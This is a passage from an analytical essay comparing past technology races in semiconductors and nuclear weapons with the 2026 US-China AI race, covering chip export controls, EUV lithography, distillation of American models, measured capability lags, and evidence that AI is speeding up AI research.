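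The price rules seem to have helped Japanese companies more than the American companies they were meant to help. Japan's trade ministry pressed manufacturers to make fewer chips, so prices rose, and Irwin cites reports that Japanese companies made $1.2 billion on one type of DRAM in 1988 alone. *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (Baldwin, 1994) concluded that the minimum price harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. About 90% of the memory producers that gained from it were Japanese, and because it did not apply inside Japan, Japanese computer makers paid less for memory than their foreign competitors. Micron benefited, with sales growing sixfold in two years, but no American company that had left the DRAM market came back.

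### Did SEMATECH matter?

In 1987 fourteen American companies formed SEMATECH, a consortium for research on chip manufacturing. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the Defense Department paid almost half. The American share of the market later recovered, and many people in the industry give SEMATECH some of the credit.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared the research spending of SEMATECH members and non-members, allowing for differences between companies and years. They found that SEMATECH reduced its members' total research spending by about $300 million a year. They concluded that members were sharing work they would otherwise have duplicated, and that they had good reason to do so without a subsidy. Lower spending need not mean less research. If fourteen companies each planned to spend a dollar on the same experiment but ran it once together, they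 would spend thirteen dollars less and learn just as much.

Flamm and Wang, in *SEMATECH Revisited*, found serious problems in the study. The sample of 71 companies included only six of SEMATECH's fourteen members. Few of the other companies resembled them, and some made no chips. One published estimate was a hundred times too large because of a units error. When Flamm and Wang added more companies and five more years, most estimates still suggested that members spent less, but the margins of error were very wide. They also argued that a subsidy can make sense even when companies are only sharing costs, because an invention may be worth more to society than to its inventor.

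It remains unclear whether SEMATECH helped the United States overtake Japan. Companies paid more for it after government money ended in 1996, so they evidently found it useful. In his review of *Chip War*, Flamm argues that SEMATECH's most important work came later, when it coordinated the industry's plans and helped cut the time between generations of equipment from three years to two. But Irwin thinks the American recovery came mainly from leaving memory for microprocessors and specialised chips, a move SEMATECH did not lead. GCA, an American maker of the machines that print circuits, closed in 1993 despite SEMATECH's support.

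The table combines the figures above with later ones from the American industry association, Japan's trade ministry and market analysts, who do not all measure the market the same way.

| Market | At the start | In the 1980s | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips, American companies | 57% (1980) | 35% (1989) | Over 50% (1997) |
| All chips, Japanese companies | 27% (1980) | About 50% (1988) | 10% (2019) |
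| DRAM, American companies | 70% (1978) | 20% (1986) | Over 20% (2024), nearly all Micron |
| DRAM, Japanese companies | Under 30% (1978) | About 75% (1986) | Almost none |

### How Japan lost its own lead

American pressure on prices helped create Japan's next competitor. Irwin says higher DRAM prices sped up the entry of South Korean companies, which the U.S.-Japan chip agreement did not cover. Samsung and others bought Japanese equipment, kept building factories during slumps, and sold memory cheaply to personal computer makers. Japan's remaining DRAM makers merged their businesses into one company, Elpida, which Micron bought after it went bankrupt in 2012.

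Frey argues more broadly that Japanese companies were good at perfecting hardware, but much of the growth in computing during the 1990s came from software and the internet. Large groups of affiliated companies and weak competition law made it hard for new businesses to enter. This explains Japan's failure in software better than its loss of the memory market, where careful manufacturing still mattered. Cheaper competitors and a failure to keep investing seem to have been more important in memory.

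Japan also missed the rise of the foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others to sell. TSMC, founded in 1987, could pool orders from hundreds of customers to spread the cost of each new factory, while large Japanese electronics groups mostly made chips for their own products. This difference became more important as factories grew more expensive. According to Flamm's figures, a production line for the most advanced chips cost about $1 million in 1965, when 17 American companies made integrated circuits. By 2001 a factory cost $2 billion, and about three dozen companies worldwide still made the most advanced chips. Now a line costs about $15 billion, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remain.

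Japan is now trying to return. It has subsidised a TSMC factory in Kumamoto, which began mass-producing older types of chip at the end of 2024, and financed Rapidus, a company that eight large Japanese firms set up in 2022. Rapidus licenses technology from IBM and wants to mass-produce "2-nanometre" chips in 2027. (The name no longer describes the size of anything on the chip, but a smaller number means a newer generation.) By mid-2025 the government had committed about 1.7 trillion yen, and Rapidus had made its first test transistors. Even if Rapidus meets its schedule, it will be about two years behind TSMC. The harder tasks will be getting good yields and finding enough customers to keep an expensive factory busy. Japan has kept a strong position in chemicals and several kinds of chip-making equipment, so it is starting from much closer to the frontier than one would guess from its market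 share.

### Extreme ultraviolet lithography

The clearest lasting lead in the industry is in a machine. Chip makers print circuits by shining light through a pattern onto a wafer coated with a light-sensitive chemical, a process called lithography. The smallest detail that one exposure can print is roughly

*k* × wavelength ÷ *NA*

where *NA* measures how wide a cone of light the machine focuses, and *k* depends on the process and is about 0.3 in good conditions. The best older machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) and an *NA* of 1.35, which gives about 43 nanometres. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres and an *NA* of 0.33, which gives about 12.

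Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines. EUV light is very hard to produce and control. Inside the machine, a laser hits about 50,000 drops of molten tin every second, turning them into a plasma that gives off the light. Air and glass absorb it, so it has to travel through a vacuum and bounce off mirrors instead of passing through lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, so after about ten reflections 2 or 3% is left. The German company Zeiss makes the mirrors and polishes them until the bumps are smaller than an atom. Another German company, Trumpf, makes the lasers, and a California company that ASML bought in 2013 developed the light source.

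Researchers first printed patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light in the 1980s, but chip makers did not use it in mass production until about 2019. American government laboratories and Intel paid for much of the early work. Intel, Samsung and TSMC later bought shares in ASML to help pay for the rest. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, which had led lithography, gave up on EUV. ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024, for around $200 million or more each. A newcomer would have to pay for decades of development and then find customers in a market where a few dozen machines a year meet most of the demand.

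ASML's lead depends on the money and practical skill that Arbel and Tokson point to, and also on having the only large group of customers, whose engineers report faults that ASML can then correct. A competitor copying its machines would have to learn the same lessons without those customers. No single country holds the lead, though. The United States cannot build a complete EUV machine, but it can block sales because the machines contain American technology, and it persuaded the Dutch government not to let ASML ship one to China.

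### China since October 2022

In October 2022 the United States banned sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and of equipment for making advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of their own chipmaking equipment in 2023. China was in a much better position than the Soviet Union had been, because it already had a large chip industry with many foreign-trained engineers and had been able to buy nearly everything except EUV machines.

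China responded by speeding up the development of its chip industry. A third state investment fund, announced in May 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). Chinese companies also stocked up on older chipmaking equipment, and more than a third of ASML's machine sales in 2024 went to China.

Chipmakers without EUV mainly work around the lack of it by printing each fine layer in several passes with deep ultraviolet light, shifting the pattern slightly each time. SMIC, China's leading foundry, used this method to make the 7-nanometre processor that appeared in a Huawei phone in August 2023. TSMC had mass-produced chips of that generation five years earlier. Extra passes take time and create more chances for error. If each one spoiled 1% of the chips, thirty extra passes would leave only 74% working.

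Large chips are harder to make than small ones, because a single defect can ruin a chip and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the yield, or share of chips that work, is about *e*^(−*AD*), where *A* is the chip's area and *D* is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.15 defects per square centimetre, a phone chip of one square centimetre has a yield of 86%, but an AI chip of six square centimetres has a yield of 41%. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's AI chips was close to 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. In June 2025 a US Commerce Department official told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia, the leading American designer, was selling millions. The official's estimate may be low, since American officials have a reason to say that the controls are working,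 and Chinese output has probably grown since.

TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025) summarizes an interview in which Miller estimated that SMIC was five to six years behind TSMC in July 2025. He blamed SMIC's dependence on Western equipment. According to the summary, smugglers had also moved millions of chips through shell companies, so the controls on finished chips leaked much more than the controls on large machines, which are easier to track and need regular service from the manufacturer.

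China is also building its own equipment. Its companies make good machines for etching and for depositing thin layers, but lithography has been much harder. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret project in Shenzhen had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year, with help from former ASML engineers. The prototype could produce EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. That would still be more than ten years after TSMC's first EUV chips, and making chips reliably and cheaply may take years longer.

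The controls probably slowed China's production but gave it more reason to become independent. Before 2022, a Chinese chip maker had little reason to buy unproven local equipment when it could have the best foreign machines. Afterwards it had to buy local, which gave Chinese equipment makers the customers they needed to improve. The controls should therefore have their largest effect in the first few years, and may do less, or even backfire, later.

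Flamm notices that Miller thinks controls had little effect on the Soviet Union but could be devastating for China, and asks what changed. A large part of the answer is that the industry has become more concentrated. In the 1960s many companies could make chips with fairly simple equipment, and Soviet agents could buy that equipment through middlemen. Since then, equipment making has split into specialised businesses, some with only one or two suppliers, so a copier has to obtain more things from fewer sellers of each.

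### Why the bomb was easier to match

Copying an older design helps a lagging chipmaker less than it helped the Soviet atomic bomb program, because a chip's value depends on what others are using. The first Soviet bomb followed an American design from four years earlier and could still destroy a city. A copy of a four-year-old chip would also work, but rivals would by then be selling chips about four times as powerful at a similar price.

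Chips are useful to an economy only in the millions and at a reasonable price. A few dozen nuclear bombs, by contrast, can make an enemy cautious, and a frightened government hardly cares what they cost. The Soviet Union did well where it needed small numbers at any cost, as with the bugs it planted in American embassy typewriters. Even with bombs, it took decades to match the American stockpile.

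Leading chip companies also sell their products worldwide and use the profits to develop the next generation, while the trailing state's taxpayers have to pay for a programme that sells little abroad. A bomb programme, by contrast, is an expense for both the leader and the follower.

Some semiconductor leads have lasted because chip engineers have to relearn much of their process with every generation, and those who make the most chips learn it first. The role of skill that comes only from practice is easy to exaggerate, because making plutonium also took such skill, which spies could not supply, but the Soviet Union could keep using it once it had learned how.

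In the 1940s the Americans thought they had a similar choke point in uranium, but Soviet prospectors found enough of it. ASML's position is stronger because a rival would have to develop its own EUV machines, which is harder than finding ore. But a forecast for China that rests mainly on what it cannot buy has the same weakness as the American assumption about uranium. The prototype in Shenzhen could be the sort of evidence that analysts explained away in the 1940s, like the calcium shipments from Germany.

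## How have trailing AI developers responded so far?

Since October 2022, Chinese AI companies have had much less access to advanced chips than American ones, but they have stayed far closer to their American competitors than Soviet computer makers ever came to IBM. By most estimates, the best Chinese models of 2026 were four to eight months behind the best American ones. AI improves so fast that this lag could mean a large gap in ability, and the gap could widen now that AI does part of the research at the leading companies.

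### From AlphaGo to ChatGPT

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at Go, a board game from China. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, the Chinese player then ranked first in the world, and the Chinese authorities stopped live broadcasts of the match. Two months later the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030.

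People often call AlphaGo China's Sputnik. Both were public feats that anyone could understand, and neither directly harmed the loser. But AlphaGo can only partly explain China's 2017 national AI plan. Governments rarely write a national plan in two months, the time between AlphaGo's win over Ke Jie and the plan's release. Chinese ministries had also issued a three-year AI programme in May 2016, and the Obama administration published its own AI strategy that October. The matches probably helped officials who already wanted to spend more on AI.

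OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after the first American chip controls. Baidu, China's leading search company, presented a competing chatbot in March 2023, but the demonstrations were recorded and Baidu's share price fell. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, which later came close to the American companies, both started in 2023. The Chinese government did not let companies open their chatbots to the general public until the end of August, after it had written rules about their content. Google was trailing too, although its researchers had invented the transformer. Its managers declared a "code red" and released a chatbot within four months of ChatGPT's release.

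Some trailing developers gave up trying to build leading models. The German company Aleph Alpha did so in 2024 and began helping businesses and governments use AI. The Beijing company 01.AI stopped training very large models around the start of 2025. Commercial followers often give up when they are far behind, as the patent-race models predict. 01.AI's withdrawal made little difference to China's place in the race, because other Chinese companies carried on.

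### What DeepSeek learned from o1

OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI had trained the model to reason at length before answering, which made it much better at maths and programming. The company explained little about the training and showed users only summaries of the reasoning, partly to stop competitors from copying it. DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later and the finished model, R1, on 20 January 2025.

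DeepSeek's lag behind OpenAI is usually given as four months, counted from OpenAI's preview of o1 to DeepSeek's release of R1. But R1 scored about the same as the finished o1, which OpenAI had released on 5 December, so by that measure the lag was under seven weeks. DeepSeek had caught up with the models OpenAI was selling, but not with o3, a much stronger model that OpenAI had announced on 20 December and did not release to the public until April 2025.

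DeepSeek had a head start. In February 2024, seven months before the o1 preview, it published the training method it would later use for R1. According to its paper on R1, which *Nature* published in September 2025, the model learned to reason largely by trial and error, on problems whose answers a computer could check. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied doing so deliberately, but acknowledged that the web pages it used to train the underlying model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

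DeepSeek seems to have learned from o1 that a method it was already exploring deserved much more effort. Similarly, the American Bravo test helped Soviet physicists choose a design. DeepSeek then published its method and its model, R1, which made it much easier for later developers to build reasoning models. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met China's premier on the day R1 came out and Xi Jinping a month later.

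### The models of 2026

Chinese companies released strong models in quick succession in 2026. DeepSeek's V4 Pro came out in April, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on 16 June and Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 16 July. All three are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. In July Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind.

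K3's results varied widely by test. On 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026), *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* In cyberattack tests by British and American government testers, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. In the same report, K3 never took full control of the target when tested on 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

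The Chinese government has put much of its effort into spreading AI through the economy. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and official documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that Beijing was encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper to use in manufacturing. The official documents did not specifically tell companies to copy American models. Officials seem to want both a strong developer at the frontier and cheap models in every factory, so China is accelerating at the frontier while also competing to spread AI through the economy, the contest Ding thinks matters more.

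### Measuring the gap

Estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ mostly because people measure it in different units. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says the gap has "effectively closed", and Business Today (2026) puts the American lead in March at 2.7%. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compares this with a gap of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in 2023. These figures appear to be on different scales. The older ones are differences in the share of test questions that models answered correctly, while the newer one seems to come from a leaderboard on which people choose between two models' answers. A leading model there scores around 1,500, so a 2.7% lead is about 40 points, which means people would prefer its answer about 56% of the time. But the scale has no natural zero, so adding 1,000 to every score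 would cut the lead to 1.6% without any change in the models.

The AI gap between China and the US is probably narrowing, but other percentages don't show how long China would need to catch up either. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

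The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of dozens of benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and measures how long Chinese models take to match each American score. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen, and every model at the frontier has been American.

The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a method from educational testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

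1 / (1 + *e*^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best fit all the results, with equal weight for each subject. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI then looks for the date when an American model had the same ability as the model being tested. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. The newer GPT-5.5 was far ahead of both, and would have succeeded about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

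CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyberattacks, though, it came close to a four-month-old American model.

| Chinese model | Who compared it | American model of about the same ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | METR, on its software tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 8 to 9 months |
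| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026, cyberattacks only | CAISI | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |

DeepSeek and CAISI reached such different conclusions about the same model because they used different tests. DeepSeek chose its own benchmarks, whereas CAISI fixed its list before seeing any results and included tests that are not public. One of them, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 42% on it and V4 Pro 44%, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. All three models scored at least 95% on three school maths contests, so those tests could no longer show a gap between them.

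CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, which is a reason for some caution about its figures. But those figures are close to Epoch's, and CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them itself, so others can repeat much of the work.

### Original work, publication and distillation

Chinese developers have caught up partly by using what others published, above all the transformer and the open Llama models. They have also done original work, such as DeepSeek's cheaper methods for training and running large models. CAISI found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that analysts partly credit this kind of efficiency for the narrowing gap.

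The argument is mostly about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had caught three Chinese companies collecting answers from its Claude models, which it does not sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of them to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The companies mostly wanted Claude's skill at programming and using other software. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which gave it a reward signal for training its own model.

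Sixteen million exchanges contain little text compared with what a model first trains on. At 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, they would total 32 billion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V3, the model underneath R1, on about 14.8 trillion. But distillation is most useful in the last stage of training, when developers teach particular skills with far less data. In one project that Reuters found, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. Anthropic's count suggests that distilling Claude helped MiniMax much more than it helped DeepSeek, which made less than 1% of the exchanges. The count excludes any accounts that Anthropic missed and any copying from other companies' models.

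Distillation also shortens the delay that made copying so unrewarding for Soviet computer makers. The builders of Ryad took seven or eight years to deliver a copy of an IBM machine. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic says the Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on American models, but it competes with these companies and supports the chip controls that this claim helps to justify. When American officials complained about distillation at talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials defended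 it as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no firm commitments.

Nobody has published a way to measure how much of K3's ability came from distillation and how much from its developer's own work. Its failures in cyberattacks may be a clue, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as an explanation for them. American companies try to block requests for help with serious attacks, so a developer who relied on their models' answers would have few good examples to train on.

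Events since the autumn are a better test, because American companies have made distillation harder. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November that Z.ai had missed its planned date for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (adjustable numbers), partly because of safeguards against distillation. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has a quarter as many parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. If this is true, Z.ai made up for some of the lost copying with original work, at least for a while.

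### What a six-month lag is worth

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives them a large set of tasks, mostly in software, that skilled people have also done. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take people. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR's earlier estimates were about seven months, for models since 2019, and then about four months.

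With a lag *L* of six months and a doubling time *d* of 3.6 months, the leader's model can complete tasks about 3.2 times as long (2^(6/3.6)). If the best American model could complete 27-hour tasks with a 50% success rate, a Chinese model six months behind on the same curve would complete tasks of about eight and a half hours at that rate. The table gives this factor for other values.

| Lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
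|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4.0 | 4.7 |

The factor is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every change of method. A systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but if it affected every model equally, it would cancel out when one horizon is divided by another.

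But a model that can handle tasks three times as long is not three times as useful, and nobody knows how much the difference would matter in a war or a laboratory. A 50% success rate is also too low for most work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam compared METR-style estimates for an 80% success rate with what OpenAI and Google had reported about their own staff's use of AI. He found that the estimates were 33 times longer than the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than the one inside Google.

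METR's tasks also suit AI better than much real work does, because a computer can check most of the answers. The update included some tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that when models designed new tests for AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. If research depends on this kind of judgement, a lead of 3.2 in task length might mean a much smaller lead in research.

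The factor also leaves out quantity, in which the United States is probably further ahead because it has more chips.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The view that the first transformative AI would be decisive depends on AI improving its successors. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic looking for evidence of this. They interviewed about fifteen employees and saw data on released and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate on well-specified tasks.

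On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, its models' scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's staff were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the increase. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR's staff also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

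Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, estimated how much AI must be helping Anthropic's staff if this is right. The rough reasoning in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, is that a model's ability grows with the computing power used to train it and with better methods. If each normally provides half the growth and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast to double the overall growth rate. If methods normally provide two-thirds of the growth, they have to improve two and a half times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

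Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power does not increase, researchers have to become 2² to 3², or 4 to 9, times as productive. Each improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra estimates about 10 times. Anthropic employees informally estimated 12 times.

In this calculation, doubling the pace of progress takes a great deal of help from AI because computing power limits the effect of that help. If experiments mattered more than Cotra assumed, researchers would need to be even more productive to achieve the same result, and further gains would be harder to get.

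When METR's staff included models from every developer, the speed-up fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, which would exaggerate its progress since. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, suggests that Anthropic got a large one-off gain, which would not compound, when it introduced a bigger family of models, followed by a moderate acceleration to about 1.6 times the old pace. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have recently broken the trend in how well they predict text, but not in broader measures of ability. METR's researchers offer the hypothesis that the models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

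AI is probably speeding up research substantially at one leading company. There is much less evidence that each round of improvement makes the next one faster, as a runaway lead would require. The growth of METR's time horizons seems to have sped up only slightly in recent months, from doubling every 4 months to every 3.6 months.

### Has the gap widened?

Before the acceleration, the leading models gained about 15 points a year on Epoch's index, so a six-month lag meant a gap of about 7.5 points. At 1.4 times that pace, the same lag would mean a gap of 10.5 points, and at 1.9 times, about 14. To keep the gap at 7.5 points, Chinese developers would have had to shorten their lag to about four months in the first case and three in the second.

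Chinese developers don't seem to have fallen further behind by the middle of 2026. CAISI's estimates of their lag fell from eight months in April to six in June, which is close to Epoch's average since 2023. A Mozilla report that Tom's Hardware covered in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gave a lower figure. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found that open-weight models had lagged closed ones by an average of four months since January, slightly more than the three months Epoch reported in October 2025. That is not quite the same comparison, though Chinese companies make most of the best open-weight models.

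So the lag in months has changed little, while the gap in ability has probably grown somewhat. This is weak evidence that a lead in AI widens, because the lags are uncertain by a month or two and the Chinese companies may have sped up as well, as in Kokotajlo's analogy of a wind that pushes both cars. They can use AI for their own research, including American models that they reach through resellers.

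The next year will be harder to interpret because, on 19 November, an American rule took effect that requires licences for Chinese companies to use large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in data centres abroad. People familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the company expected the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost that access completely. With a twelve-month interval, its newest model would be six months old on average instead of three. That would add three months to Moonshot's average lag and, at METR's doubling time, multiply the gap by about 1.8. The headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible Chinese lag at up to nine months, which would be a factor of 5.7 at the same doubling time.

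If the gap widens in 2027, people will disagree about why, because recursive self-improvement in America, the chip rule and the safeguards against distillation would all widen it. The clearest sign of self-improvement would be American companies pulling away from each other, because the chip rule does not hold any of them back.

### Would a rival notice the milestone?

An AI milestone may leave no trace like the radioactive dust that revealed the first Soviet atomic bomb. Anthropic's written threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is met when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra read METR's assessment and the company's definition, and concluded that Anthropic had probably met it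 already. They disagreed about whether Anthropic had met a threshold it had defined itself, and a foreign government would have even less information to judge by.

According to METR, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that the staff had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors speed up. This makes sense for a leader, but a trailing state can now read that research at Anthropic has sped up, without being able to check by how much or why.

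Every lag in the table above compares models that companies chose to release. The true lag is

measured lag + time the leader holds back its best model − time the follower holds back its own

If the measured lag is six months, but an American company keeps its best model private for three months and a Chinese company for one, the true lag is eight months. At METR's doubling time, the leader is then ahead by a factor of 4.7 instead of 3.2. A company that used its best model only for its own research could increase its lead a great deal without any change in the published figures.

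The United States can learn more about China's position in AI than China can learn about America's. CAISI can download the leading Chinese models and test them on its own computers, while Chinese researchers can at most send questions to American models through resellers. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, American estimates of China's position would get worse too.

In Koubi's model, each state knows how far the other has got, and the loser's response depends on knowing that it has lost. Suppose a trailing state would lose R₂ = 1.5 in each period if its rival had the milestone, but thinks there is only a one in four chance that the rival has it. Until it learned more, it would act on an expected loss of 0.375. Under the formula given earlier, it would spend three-quarters less than if it were certain the rival had the milestone, and its chance of finishing a stage in each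 period would be 0.36 instead of 0.57. If the rival had reached the milestone, the trailing state would spend far too little until it found out.

A government might also make the opposite mistake, reading Cotra's warning that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year and wrongly concluding that a rival was about to win. American officials made that mistake about German physicists and Soviet missiles, and each time they spent heavily to catch up with a competitor who was behind them.
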